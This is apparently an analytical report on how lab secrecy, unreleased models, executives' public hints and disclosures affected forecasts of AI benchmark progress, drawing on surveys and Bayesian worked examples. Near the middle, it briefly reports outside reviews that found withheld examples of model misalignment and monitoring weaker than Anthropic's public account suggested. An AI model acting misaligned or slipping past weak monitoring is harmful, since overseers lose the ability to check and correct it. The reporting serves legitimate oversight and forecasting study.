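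OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reported that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive consumer service. OpenAI released ten summaries of the model's reasoning and computer-checkable versions of many proofs, and said it was working to release the model itself. Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026) quoted mathematicians advising the company who called the publication "the beginning, not the completion".

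The number of attempts is unusually valuable to forecasters. The 372 successes alone show that such results are possible, but not how often to expect them. With the 4,000 attempts as well, an outsider can roughly estimate the chance of success on the next open problem, allowing for the fact that OpenAI chose which problems to try.

OpenAI did not say when the model first worked, so outsiders cannot calculate how long it kept the model secret. Its statement linked the words "internal frontier model" to a separate page about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, so it had apparently already disclosed the model's existence. In July 2025, it had also announced its Olympiad result months before it planned to release a model of that ability.

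Anthropic disclosed another unreleased model in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which few forecasters would think to read. The report covers the company's models as of 15 July, including one it calls only Model 2. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, treated the model's existence as one of the document's revelations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Model 2 scored about 1.5 points higher than Claude Mythos 5, the released successor to Mythos Preview, on Anthropic's capability index. The error bars were wide, and Model 2 had not been through Anthropic's full set of pre-release tests. Staff found it noticeably better at many internal tasks. A forecaster who knew about Model 2 in July would have known that Anthropic was still improving its models, but would have had little reason to change a forecast of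 the top public score.

### How long the secrets lasted

The table lists separate disclosure lags for a model's existence, scores and method, each measured from the event in the second column.

| Model or program | Working inside the company | Existence | Scores | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022, training finished | About 7 months | About 7 months | OpenAI withheld the details at release |
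| o1 | October or November 2023, researchers convinced | Weeks by leak, about 10 months officially | Up to about 10 months | About 14 months, through DeepSeek's R1 |
| Claude Code | September 2024, project begun | About 5 months | No standard score | Similar loops public since 2023 |
| Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026, first wide internal use | About 1 month by leak, 6 weeks officially | 6 weeks | Anthropic withheld the key advance |
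| Model 2 | By 15 July 2026, start date unpublished | Public in August 2026 | One index figure, August 2026 | Unpublished |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | Date unpublished | Public by 6 October 2026 | Results public on 6 October 2026 | Reasoning summaries, no training method |

The lag for scores appears to have fallen from seven months for GPT-4 to six weeks for Mythos Preview, but the two periods start at different stages of development. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 when its seven months began. By 24 February, when the six weeks began, Anthropic had trained Mythos Preview enough for staff to find it useful, so counting from the end of pretraining would give a longer lag. But Epoch AI's comparison implies that Anthropic kept improving the model after the early version, which would make the lag for the final scores shorter than six weeks. The table also lists only famous cases, so it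 would leave out a model that a company abandoned or released within two weeks of finishing it.

Labs take longer to disclose methods than scores, and the delays for methods have shown no sign of shrinking. When OpenAI announced o1 in 2024, it disclosed that reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked, but a rival published the first detailed recipe. Anthropic has published hundreds of pages about what Mythos Preview can do and very little about why it can do it. These delays matter most for long-range forecasts, because forecasters can use knowledge of a method to judge whether the trend is about to steepen, whereas a score shows only where the trend stood on one date.

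### What working inside a lab is worth

Buck Shlegeris, who drafted his and Anders's essay, tried to put one number on the whole advantage. He compared having a job at a frontier company, with the usual access to private information, to knowing now everything he would know n months later. He said he would value the two equally, as sources of knowledge for making AI go well, if n were 2.5.

He reached it by considering three kinds of knowledge. The first was how companies train their models to behave safely and how their staff respond to evidence of trouble. He thought employees had their largest advantage over outsiders here, since companies publish very little about character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. Some employees he knows changed their views of the risk moderately after learning such details, while others said it made little difference.

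He ranked knowledge of models' abilities second. GPT-4 and o1 were large secrets, but companies now tend to release models soon after they finish testing them, so he doubted that staff were still far ahead. He ranked technical methods last, mainly because open-weight models, which anyone can download and study, were not far behind the companies' private ones despite being trained with less computing power and worse data. If the companies had many powerful secret methods, the gap should be wider. He conceded that open-weight developers probably train partly on the outputs of private models, which makes the gap look smaller than the difference in methods.

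The figure is a guess by Shlegeris, who is well connected but said he was not very sure of it. He said the company staff he had asked gave a similar median answer, and he wished someone would do a proper survey. An ordinary forecaster, who hears less gossip than Shlegeris does, would learn more from the same job. But the job would reveal only one company's secrets, while the crystal ball would show news from every company.

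The larger problem is that his question wasn't about predicting benchmark scores. He gave the most weight to knowledge of safety practices, which helps very little in forecasting a mathematics test. He thought insiders' present advantage was fairly small on the kinds of knowledge that do help. A benchmark forecaster might therefore gain less than 2.5 months from working at a lab in an ordinary period, and much more in a period with a secret like o1.

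If 2.5 months is nonetheless right for benchmark forecasts, someone forecasting 12 months ahead with inside information would do as well as an outsider forecasting 9.5 months ahead. If the typical error grows in proportion to the time ahead, the insider's error is 21% smaller. If it grows with the square root of the time, as it does when progress drifts randomly around a trend, the reduction is only 11%. At three months ahead, the same head start cuts the error by 83% or 59%. On these assumptions, secrecy could explain most of the error in a forecast for the next quarter and about a tenth to a fifth of the error in a forecast for the next year. Mythos Preview is consistent with this, since moving 2.5 months along Epoch AI's line would have closed about a third of the seven-month gap.

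### Competition and automated research

Shlegeris expected competition to shrink insiders' advantage for a while. OpenAI had a long lead when it held GPT-4 back, and he thought it could no longer risk keeping a leading model to itself for seven months. But while competition should shorten the lag for scores, since publishing them attracts customers and investors, it should lengthen the lag for methods, since publishing those helps rivals. The table roughly fits this pattern.

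Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview mainly because of how it could help attackers, but published its scores on the day it announced the model. Forecasters therefore lost much less information than they had through the secrecy around GPT-4, even though the public could not use Mythos Preview.

Automated research could reverse the trend. If a company's models speed up its research, the company pulls further ahead. It then has less need to sell its best model and more reason to use it internally. Shlegeris expected the leading company to become more opaque in that case, with later releases and less gossip. Products such as Claude Code would add to the opacity, because users who see only the finished work learn less about the model that did it.

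Some of the evidence on how much AI has sped up AI research is secret. In April 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had not reached its threshold for automated research, which was compressing two years of progress into one, but it was less confident of this than for any earlier model. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. The central estimate there was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a speed-up above two plausible. METR read the private version and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators.

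When research speeds up, the same publication delay hides more progress from outsiders. If progress doubles its pace, a six-week delay hides as much as a twelve-week delay did before. If the leading company also waits twice as long to publish, it hides four times as much as it did before. Companies were still publishing scores quickly in the autumn of 2026. But Anthropic in July and OpenAI in October each had a model in-house that the public could not use, and OpenAI's was making progress on open mathematical problems.

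### Disclosure rules and outside reviewers

Besides the quarterly summaries on internal models, California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, "New York RAISE Act", November 2026). An incident report might reveal that a company has a powerful unreleased model, but these duties concern safety plans and accidents, so they are unlikely to give forecasters benchmark scores.

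Outside reviewers learn more about the labs' internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR assessed the risks from AI agents inside the companies using their most capable internal models. The period included the first three weeks of Anthropic's internal use of Mythos Preview. Anthropic went further in October, when it gave six METR staff company computers, desks and nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team, according to Akinai's Japanese article *Anthropic gives six METR staff employee-level access* (2026).

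Two METR reviews drew on material that companies had withheld from the public. The first, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, predates the new access and was based only on the internal version of the August report. The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, largely because the models were not yet capable enough. But examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but asked only for minor changes.

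In November, the second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk from them was low. In both cases, people who saw private information came away with more concern than the public text had conveyed. Two reviews of one company's report are a small sample, and they concern risk and the pace of research rather than any benchmark. They do support the suspicion that a company's public account leans towards reassurance, and a forecaster could allow for that without private information.

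METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Forecasters can therefore treat METR's conclusions as a well-informed opinion but cannot check them. The reviewers were also uncertain, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which Anthropic's own researchers did not know how to reconcile either.

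## What lab leaders and staff said in public beforehand

Executives and researchers at AI companies give interviews, speak at conferences and post on social media, sometimes about unreleased work. Some of these remarks came months before a major announcement, and others were never followed by one. Outsiders had to judge at the time which ones mattered.

### Talk of reasoning in 2023

Noam Brown described the idea behind o1 in public before he joined OpenAI. In a podcast that the AI company Imbue (2023) released in February, he said that researchers were scaling up the training of language models while the computation used for each answer stayed fixed. He thought a general way to use more computation at answer time would bring "huge, huge gains". When he joined OpenAI that July, he wrote on X that he would try to make the methods he had developed for games such as poker truly general. A reader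 could fairly infer that OpenAI thought the problem was worth hiring for, but not that anyone had solved it. By Brown's account, the conclusive evidence came three or four months later.

In June 2023 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, told Wired that its next model, Gemini, would combine "some of the strengths of AlphaGo-type systems" with the language abilities of large models. The Decoder's *Deepmind founder shares details on Gemini, Google's next-gen response to GPT-4* took this to mean reinforcement learning and tree search, used for planning and solving problems. Hassabis was right about the field's direction, but OpenAI was first to release such a model, o1, which Sequoia Capital called "the most general merging" of the two approaches to date. A forecaster who took Hassabis literally would have expected a reasoning model sooner than one appeared, and from Google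 DeepMind rather than OpenAI.

The same article included Sam Altman's remark that OpenAI would not begin training GPT-5 for at least six months. The Decoder concluded that a launch in 2024 seemed likely, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

Altman gave his best-known hint on 16 November 2023, the day before OpenAI's board fired him, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in San Francisco. In remarks printed by the NZ Herald, he said he had been in the room four times in OpenAI's history "when we sort of push the veil of ignorance back". The latest was in the previous couple of weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI*. This matches Brown's date for the reasoning breakthrough. A listener could infer that Altman had just seen something he considered important, but not what it was or when the public would see it.

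Axios recalled the remark in July 2024, eight months after it was made, and pointed out that OpenAI's latest product was only GPT-4o. Anyone who checked the hint then would have concluded that it had not come true. OpenAI announced o1 two months later.

In the same appearance, Altman compared an advance to the first iPhone. He was probably talking about the public's reaction to ChatGPT, but after Reuters reported on Q*, CryptoSlate's *Secret behind OpenAI drama may be a step toward AGI* suggested that he had been alluding to that project. In the remarks it quoted, Altman called the advance the biggest update "for people" because they now accepted that powerful AI was coming, and he expected "incremental updates" afterwards.

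### Hints and denials in 2024

After Altman returned to OpenAI, The Verge asked him about Q*, and he called the reports an "unfortunate leak". The Decoder took this as indirect confirmation, since he could easily have denied an invented story. His answer confirmed that the project existed but not how capable it was.

In January 2024, Altman told Bill Gates that reasoning might be the most important area of progress in the next two years (excerpted in Slashdot, *Bill Gates Interviews Sam Altman, Who Predicts Fastest Tech Revolution 'By Far'*). In March he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that GPT-4 "kind of sucks" compared with where OpenAI needed to be (Morris 2024, *Sam Altman is over GPT-4*). He declined to discuss Q* and, according to Futurism, said that OpenAI had not "cracked the code yet" on reasoning.

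By then some of OpenAI's researchers had been convinced for about four months that their method worked. Altman may have meant that the method was far from finished, or that it fell short of what he would call reasoning, but a listener would have concluded that OpenAI was still searching for a method that worked.

In March 2024, a year after GPT-4's release, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI, predicted that the past year would prove "the slowest 12 months of AI progress for quite some time to come" (post preserved in Willison 2024). Progress in mathematics did speed up over the following year, when o1 and o3 appeared. But Aschenbrenner could have made this prediction from a general expectation that progress would accelerate, without knowing about either model.

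### Mira Murati's reassurance

Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, spoke at a Fortune dinner in San Francisco on 11 June 2024 (Kopytoff, 2024, *OpenAI’s Mira Murati fires back at Elon Musk*). She told Fortune that the models in OpenAI's labs were "not that far ahead" of what the public could use for free. In the longer passage that Willison (2024) quotes, she contrasted this with how earlier technologies had reached the world, and said it gave people time to prepare for advanced AI.

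Listeners took the remark as a forecast. In *OpenAI CTO dampens expectations of radically improved AI models*, The Decoder inferred that no major leap was imminent. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, saw the remark as confirmation that the technology had plateaued. Around the same time, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, was promising major advances within the year.

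Scott was right. OpenAI staff had been demonstrating Q* privately since early 2024, and the company announced o1 three months after Murati spoke. In mathematics, at least, OpenAI's internal work was far ahead of its public models.

The most natural reading of Murati's remark led to the wrong forecast, though the remark has two defences. If "far ahead" refers to time, three months is not far. Murati may also have been thinking of general-purpose models trained at a larger scale, where OpenAI had only just begun its next big run. A listener could not have known which comparison she had in mind.

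### The five levels

Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward ‘human-level’ problem solving* reported that on 9 July 2024 OpenAI's leaders showed staff a scale for progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). The company defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Level 1 was a chatbot, and Level 2 was a "Reasoner" that could solve basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate but no tools. Levels 3 to 5 were systems that take actions for days at a time, systems that innovate, and systems that do the work of a whole organisation.

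A spokesperson confirmed that executives had told staff OpenAI was at Level 1 but close to Level 2. An anonymous source said the executives had also demonstrated a GPT-4-based research project with new skills resembling human reasoning. About nine weeks later, OpenAI announced o1, which fit the description of Level 2 fairly well.

This was the most useful hint of the year because the levels came with a definition that outsiders could check, whereas Altman's remark at APEC could have referred to almost anything. Outsiders could fairly infer that OpenAI had a model much better at solving problems than GPT-4o and might release it soon, but they could not tell whether "on the cusp" meant weeks or a year.

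On 7 August Altman posted a photograph of strawberries in his garden. Reporters already knew Strawberry as the project's codename, and BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-5 Upgrade May Be Close* correctly guessed that a release was near but wrongly expected an upgrade linked to GPT-5.

### Statements since o1

In December 2024, days after the full release of o1, OpenAI employee Vahid Kazemi wrote that "we have already achieved AGI". Al-Sibai noted in *OpenAI Employee Says They've "Already Achieved AGI"* that Kazemi conceded no model was better than every human at every task. His claim depended on a loose definition of AGI and on a model the public could already use, so it contained no information about unreleased work.

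In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI now knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it", and staff posted teasers that some fans took as a sign that the company had already built something extraordinary. On 20 January Fortune (2025) reported that Altman had told fans to cut their expectations "100x". OpenAI had better reasoning models on the way, including o3, but it released nothing that spring that matched the rumours.

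That July, Altman wrote that GPT-5 was coming soon and said on a podcast that he had given it a question he did not understand and it had "answered it perfectly", according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5 in August*. He was right about the timing, as OpenAI released the model on 7 August. Users complained that it had a colder personality, and the company brought back GPT-4o. Roytburg (2025) covered Altman's apology in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*. The complaints don't show that Altman exaggerated GPT-5's abilities, but one well-answered question was weak evidence of them.

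The Olympiad announcement that same July was much more informative because it included a score on a known set of problems. Outsiders could infer that OpenAI had a general improvement in reasoning that it would not release for months. The next results supported this inference. In August OpenAI entered the same model, unmodified, in the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. It reached the 98th percentile, up from the 49th for OpenAI's system the year before, according to The Decoder. In September GPT-5 and an experimental model together solved all 12 problems at the world finals of a university programming contest, where the best human team solved 11 (Willison, 2025). But an internal OpenAI model narrowly lost a different programming final to a human in 2025, and OpenAI's entry beat the top humans only in 2026, according to Understanding AI's *An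 OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition*.

In February 2026 Altman said that OpenAI would have "extremely capable models soon" and that AI would take off faster than he had originally thought, The Decoder reported. A listener could infer that OpenAI had a better model in-house, but that is nearly always true between releases. GPT-6 Astra followed about seven months later, but "soon" set no deadline by which anyone could have judged the remark wrong.

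On 2 September 2026 Altman told Allen (2026), in *Axios interview*, that OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon". He had already told customers at a preview that he expected Astra to be the first model that "actually invents new things in a way that matters". OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). Five weeks later OpenAI published its 722 mathematics manuscripts. A different, unreleased model wrote them, so they support Altman's claim about coming models better than his claim about Astra.

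According to Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researcher Says GPT-5.6 is Better at AI Research*, Brown said in the summer of 2026 that GPT-5.6 was better at AI research than most human interns. Constantin's *‘We now have an AI research intern’* (2026) reported that Altman announced on 29 September that OpenAI had reached its goal of an AI research intern. Someone who had heard Brown's claim should not have been surprised by Altman's. Both men work for the company that was judging its own model, so Altman's announcement added little independent evidence.

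Anonymous leak accounts have a mixed record. On Sunday 30 August 2026, Sina's *ChatGPT新模型Bel被曝预训练完成！参数高达10万亿* (2026) relayed a leak that Astra might come out the following Thursday, and it did. The account Jimmy Apples had a reputation for predicting GPT-4's release date and naming an OpenAI project months before the press did. In September 2023 it said OpenAI had achieved AGI internally, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *AGI Has Been Achieved Internally* judged untrue. Altman repeated the line on Reddit a week later, then said he was joking. A commenter on Jorterder's *Jimmy Apples, source of the rumor that OpenAI has achieved AGI internally* (2023) warned that the account deleted its posts every few months, so nobody could count its wrong predictions. The commenter also mentioned a false claim that GPT-5 had finished training in October 2022. In August 2024 another account, nicknamed Strawberry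 Man, said GPT-5 would launch within days, about a year too early.

### Reasons to exaggerate and to play down

Lab leaders can gain from making their unreleased work sound impressive. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it was reportedly discussing a sale of employees' shares that would value the company at $500 billion, up from $300 billion (Goldman, 2025). Staff who own shares benefit from excitement as much as the chief executive does. Excitement may also help with hiring, since many researchers want to work wherever they expect the next advance.

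AI companies can also gain from understating their progress. Describing a discovery helps rivals, which is one reason to say nothing about Q*, and sounding too powerful may attract regulation. At the APEC summit where he hinted at a discovery, Altman also reassured policymakers that current tools were "not that powerful" and did not need heavy regulation, though he said much stronger systems might one day need global supervision. Mollman (2023), in *What Sam Altman said about AI at a CEO summit*, quotes him calling this a "very difficult needle to thread".

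OpenAI planned to show investors its five-level scale of AI progress. Goldman (2024) observed in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* that being on the verge of Level 2 made the company look neither behind nor alarmingly far ahead. Goldman also noted that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft excluded AGI from Microsoft's licences, and that OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had been reached. Any official use of the term "AGI" therefore had commercial consequences, so a staff member's casual post was a poor guide to the company's position.

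### How much a hint is worth

A hint is evidence of a breakthrough only if the speaker would be less likely to give it without one. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that a lab has a working method that will raise scores well above trend, and that an executive would give a particular hint 60% of the time if the lab had the method and 20% of the time if it didn't. The hint is then three times as likely if the method exists, so hearing it should raise the forecaster's estimate from 10% to 25%.

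In 1,000 such situations, a lab might have a breakthrough in 100, and its executive might hint at one in 60 of those 100 and in 180 of the other 900. Then 60 of the 240 hints would come from a real breakthrough, so a forecaster who hears a hint should raise the chance of a breakthrough from 10% to 25%. Only the ratio between the two hint rates matters, so rates of 30% and 10% would give the same answer as the 60% and 20% here.

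A hint from someone who hints constantly raises the estimate much less. If an executive talks up the next model 90% of the time when there is a breakthrough and 75% of the time when there isn't, the hint is only 1.2 times as likely when there is a breakthrough, and hearing it raises the chance of one from 10% to about 12%. Many of Altman's remarks are hints of this kind. For example, he promised that GPT-4 would be the "dumbest model" people would ever have to use again, a remark that Windows Central's *Sam Altman's "GPT-4 is the dumbest model"* recalled shortly before o1's release. He could have said that in any year when he expected progress to continue.

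Estimating how often hints preceded real advances requires a record of the ones that led nowhere, which are easy to forget. People still quote Sam Altman's "veil of ignorance" remark because o1 followed it, but few remember the teasers of January 2025.

The table uses the same method to estimate how far an attentive outsider could have updated before o1, starting from 10% in early November 2023 and using six public statements. The likelihood ratios are rough judgements, and a ratio below 1 means the statement was more likely if OpenAI had no breakthrough. The table treats the statements as independent and leaves out the Reuters reports on Q* and Strawberry.

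| Date | Statement | Times likelier with a breakthrough | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Altman on the veil of ignorance | 1.5 | 14% |
| Late November 2023 | Altman calls Q* an "unfortunate leak" | 2 | 25% |
| March 2024 | Altman says OpenAI has not cracked reasoning | 0.67 | 18% |
| June 2024 | Murati says lab models are not far ahead | 0.5 | 10% |
| July 2024 | OpenAI's leaders see Level 2 as close | 4 | 31% |
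| August 2024 | Altman's strawberry photograph | 1.5 | 40% |

Murati's remark, a month before the levels meeting, would have returned this outsider to their starting estimate of 10%. By August their estimate would have risen to 40%.

How much this improves a forecast depends on whether the forecaster reports a mean or a median. Suppose the outsider expected the best score on the AIME, the mathematics contest in o1's announcement, to be 20% at the end of 2024 without a breakthrough and 75% with one. If public statements from the labs raised their probability of a breakthrough from 10% to 40%, their mean forecast would rise from 25.5% to 42%. Their median would stay at 20%, because they would still think a breakthrough less likely than not. A survey that recorded only medians would not show the change.

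The outsider's estimate depends heavily on the two denials, Altman's March remark and Murati's. If the outsider had reasoned that executives play down unreleased work whether or not it is impressive, and so had given each denial a likelihood ratio of 1, they would have reached 67%, and their median would have jumped to 75%. But they would then have to discount the hype too, and cutting the ratio for the levels meeting from 4 to 2 brings the 67% down to 50%.

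An attentive outsider could therefore have taken the possibility of a reasoning breakthrough seriously by the summer of 2024, but could hardly have been sure of it. The public statements were much less informative for forecasts made before November 2023. Brown and Hassabis had described what they hoped to build, but nobody yet had convincing evidence that it would work.

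## Forecasts made before and after a disclosure

Nobody recorded how far the public hints about reasoning models moved outsiders' forecasts. The effect of o3's announcement on 20 December 2024 is easier to measure, because AI Digest, a website that explains and demonstrates AI, was running a forecasting survey at the time. Binksmith and colleagues kept the survey open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and collected answers from 421 people. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group where two of the organisers work, reports in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that the organisers later ranked 413 of these people, 138 of whom had forecast before the announcement and 275 after it.

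Suppose B is the median forecast before a secret comes out, A is the median afterwards, and Y is the eventual result. The early forecasters' error then splits into two parts:

Y − B = (A − B) + (Y − A)

The change in forecasts after the disclosure, A − B, estimates how much not knowing the fact had affected them. The remaining error, Y − A, cannot be due to not knowing that fact, so it came from poor judgement, other secrets or later developments.

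However, A − B measures how forecasters reacted to the news, and they may have reacted too much or too little.

### The survey's five benchmarks

The organisers asked for the best score on each of five benchmarks at the end of 2025. Epoch AI published the results:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Score shown to early respondents | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Seven open-ended AI research tasks, such as fine-tuning an old language model | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
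| SWE-bench Verified | 500 repairs to real software written in Python | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 40 tasks from four hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | More than 350 simple jobs on a computer, such as adding page numbers to a document | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Several hundred original problems in advanced mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

For comparison, the median human expert scored 0.66 on RE-Bench in eight hours, and computer science students completed 72.4% of OSWorld tasks. On Cybench, the fastest human teams took between two minutes and about 25 hours per task.

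The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was seven points too high, while those for OSWorld and Cybench were about 13 and 20 points too low. The RE-Bench and OSWorld results are rough, because the RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven tasks and OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025.

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of the 684 usable ranges contained the result. The share was lowest on Cybench, at 70%, but overall these forecasters were well calibrated on benchmarks. Five results are a small sample, though, and one general advance could have pushed them all up together.

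The organisers recruited mainly through X and AI Digest's newsletter, and half the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The respondents were more optimistic about AI progress than most people, so their record is weak evidence about other outsiders. Those who expected such machines later than 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as well as the rest.

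### What the o3 announcement changed

Before OpenAI announced o3, the median forecast for FrontierMath was roughly 11%, about 30 percentage points below the eventual result of 40.7%. After the announcement, the median was roughly 51%, about 10 points above the result.

The announcement therefore moved the median by about 40 points, when 30 would have been enough. In the formula, 30 = 40 − 10. On this question, missing information accounts for all of the early respondents' miss.

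The overall median of 40% looks very accurate only because it mixes forecasts that were far too low with a larger number that were somewhat too high. If the organisers had closed the survey on 19 December, the median would have been badly wrong.

FrontierMath was unusually hard to forecast without inside information. It was only weeks old, so forecasters had no trend to extend. The model o1-preview had been public since September, and its gains on the AIME contest were a reason to expect progress in mathematics. But the most direct public evidence wrongly suggested little progress, because o1-preview had scored 1% on FrontierMath, the same as GPT-4o, which doesn't use long chains of reasoning.

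Ajeya Cotra's forecasts support this reading. Cotra knew about o1 when registering them on 13 December, a week before the announcement, and finished third on the survey's leaderboard. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reported overestimating progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. The FrontierMath forecast was too low, and that was the one benchmark where OpenAI was about to announce a large jump.

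One person's record cannot settle the matter, and Cotra erred in both directions. Cotra overestimated AI performance on most benchmarks in 2025, but underestimated how long a software task AI could complete in 2026. Cotra had also been about 80% confident that AI would not write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal by the end of 2026. Planned Obsolescence (2026) recounts that Cotra decided well before then that this forecast had failed too, though a closer look made the case more ambiguous.

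### Why the late forecasts were too high

The early respondents expected FrontierMath scores to rise by about 9 points during 2025, from 2% to 11%. The late respondents expected a rise of 27 points, from 24% to 51%. o3 seems to have led people to expect progress to speed up.

But percentage points understate progress near zero, where a model that doubles its score from 1% to 2% gains only one point. Odds avoid this problem. A score of 24% means odds of 24 to 76 of solving a problem. The late respondents' median implied that these odds would grow about 3.3-fold during the year, while the early respondents' median implied a sixfold rise from a much lower start. So o3 may have changed people's estimates of current performance without making them expect faster progress from there.

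The late respondents also started from a figure that was probably too high. The 24% came from OpenAI's tests of o3, but the final result came from Epoch AI's tests, in which o3 scored at most about 18.7%. If the respondents had applied the same 3.3-fold rise in odds to 18.7%, they would have forecast 43%, within three points of the result. Most of their error may therefore have come from test conditions that OpenAI knew better than they did, rather than from poor judgement.

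Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, acknowledged that OpenAI could also see a large fraction of the benchmark's problems and solutions, apart from a set held back for independent checks. Fortune (2025) reported this on 21 January, the day after the survey closed, so most late respondents had no chance to decide whether that access made the score less impressive. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

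The announcement also affected forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, probably for the worse. The organisers did not count OpenAI's best-of-five score of 71.7% for o3, but some respondents reasoned that scores were already at 72% and would climb quickly towards the maximum. Several of the more cautious respondents started from 55%, partly because the organisers did not update the reference scores until several weeks after the survey opened.

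AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, repeated the mistake of relying on a company's accurate score without checking how the company got it. Its forecasters started from 72% and predicted 85% by the middle of 2025. The AI Futures Project acknowledged in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the best score by then was 74.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

### Different people before and after

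The main weakness of the comparison is that the early and late respondents were different people. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher forecasts for FrontierMath. If excitement about o3 drew more of them to the survey, the 40-point jump would overstate the effect of the news on forecasts. But o3 may also have changed when respondents expected human-level AI, so correcting for those expectations could remove part of the effect we want to measure.

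Other news came out during the seven weeks. For example, the best accepted score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 55% to 62% in December. Some late respondents may also not have heard about o3, which would make the jump too small.

The leaderboard gives a rough measure of how much the late respondents gained. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project came 8th among the early respondents and 41st overall, so the top 41 included 8 of the 138 early respondents (6%) and 33 of the 275 late ones (12%). Forecasting after the announcement seems to have doubled a respondent's chance of finishing in the top tenth.

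The rankings also cover questions that o3 had little bearing on, such as how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem. But Cotra placed third, so an early forecaster could still beat almost everyone who knew about o3.

Asking the same people before and after the disclosure would be a better test. The organisers could then subtract each person's first forecast from their second, so differences between early and late respondents would no longer matter.

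### Cybench and a missed public score

Respondents started from a best Cybench score of 35% because the organisers had missed the 45% that a US government institute measured for o1. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points, from 35% to 62%. Starting from 45%, the same gain would have given a forecast of 72%, and the same proportional rise in odds would have given 71%. By this estimate, the overlooked score explains about half of the 20-point miss.

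The rest is harder to attribute. Respondents' explanations, such as expecting labs to avoid publishing high hacking scores, suggest poor judgement. Some of it may be due to private information that respondents lacked. In a similar hacking test run by OpenAI, o1 solved 23% of professional-level tasks and o3 solved 58%. OpenAI had published both figures by May 2025, but its December announcement focused on mathematics, science and coding. If someone at OpenAI already knew the 58% figure in January, they could have forecast Cybench better than any respondent.

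The result is slightly uncertain because Anthropic managed to set up only 39 of the 40 tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of those 39, which is 82%, or 80% if the missing task is counted as a failure.

### Revenue

The survey's largest underprediction was of the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, meaning the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. The median forecast was $16 billion and the result was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of respondents' 80% ranges contained the result.

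The organisers gave $4.7 billion as the current figure, but OpenAI's part dated from August 2024. Epoch AI later put the total at the end of the year at about $6.4 billion. OpenAI's accountants would have known the company's share, while outsiders depended on press reports.

The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth in revenue. The same growth from $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion, so an up-to-date starting figure would have closed about 40% of the gap. The rest arose because revenue grew nearly fivefold. Lab staff may have had a better idea of that growth than outsiders, but even OpenAI had projected only $11.6 billion in revenue for all of 2025. That projection isn't directly comparable with an annualised December figure, but it does not suggest that the company had an undisclosed forecast of $30 billion.

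### The 2022 tournament

A larger and older set of forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants, who were superforecasters and subject experts, forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had put on the AI results that occurred:

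| AI result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests | 9.3% | 21.4% |
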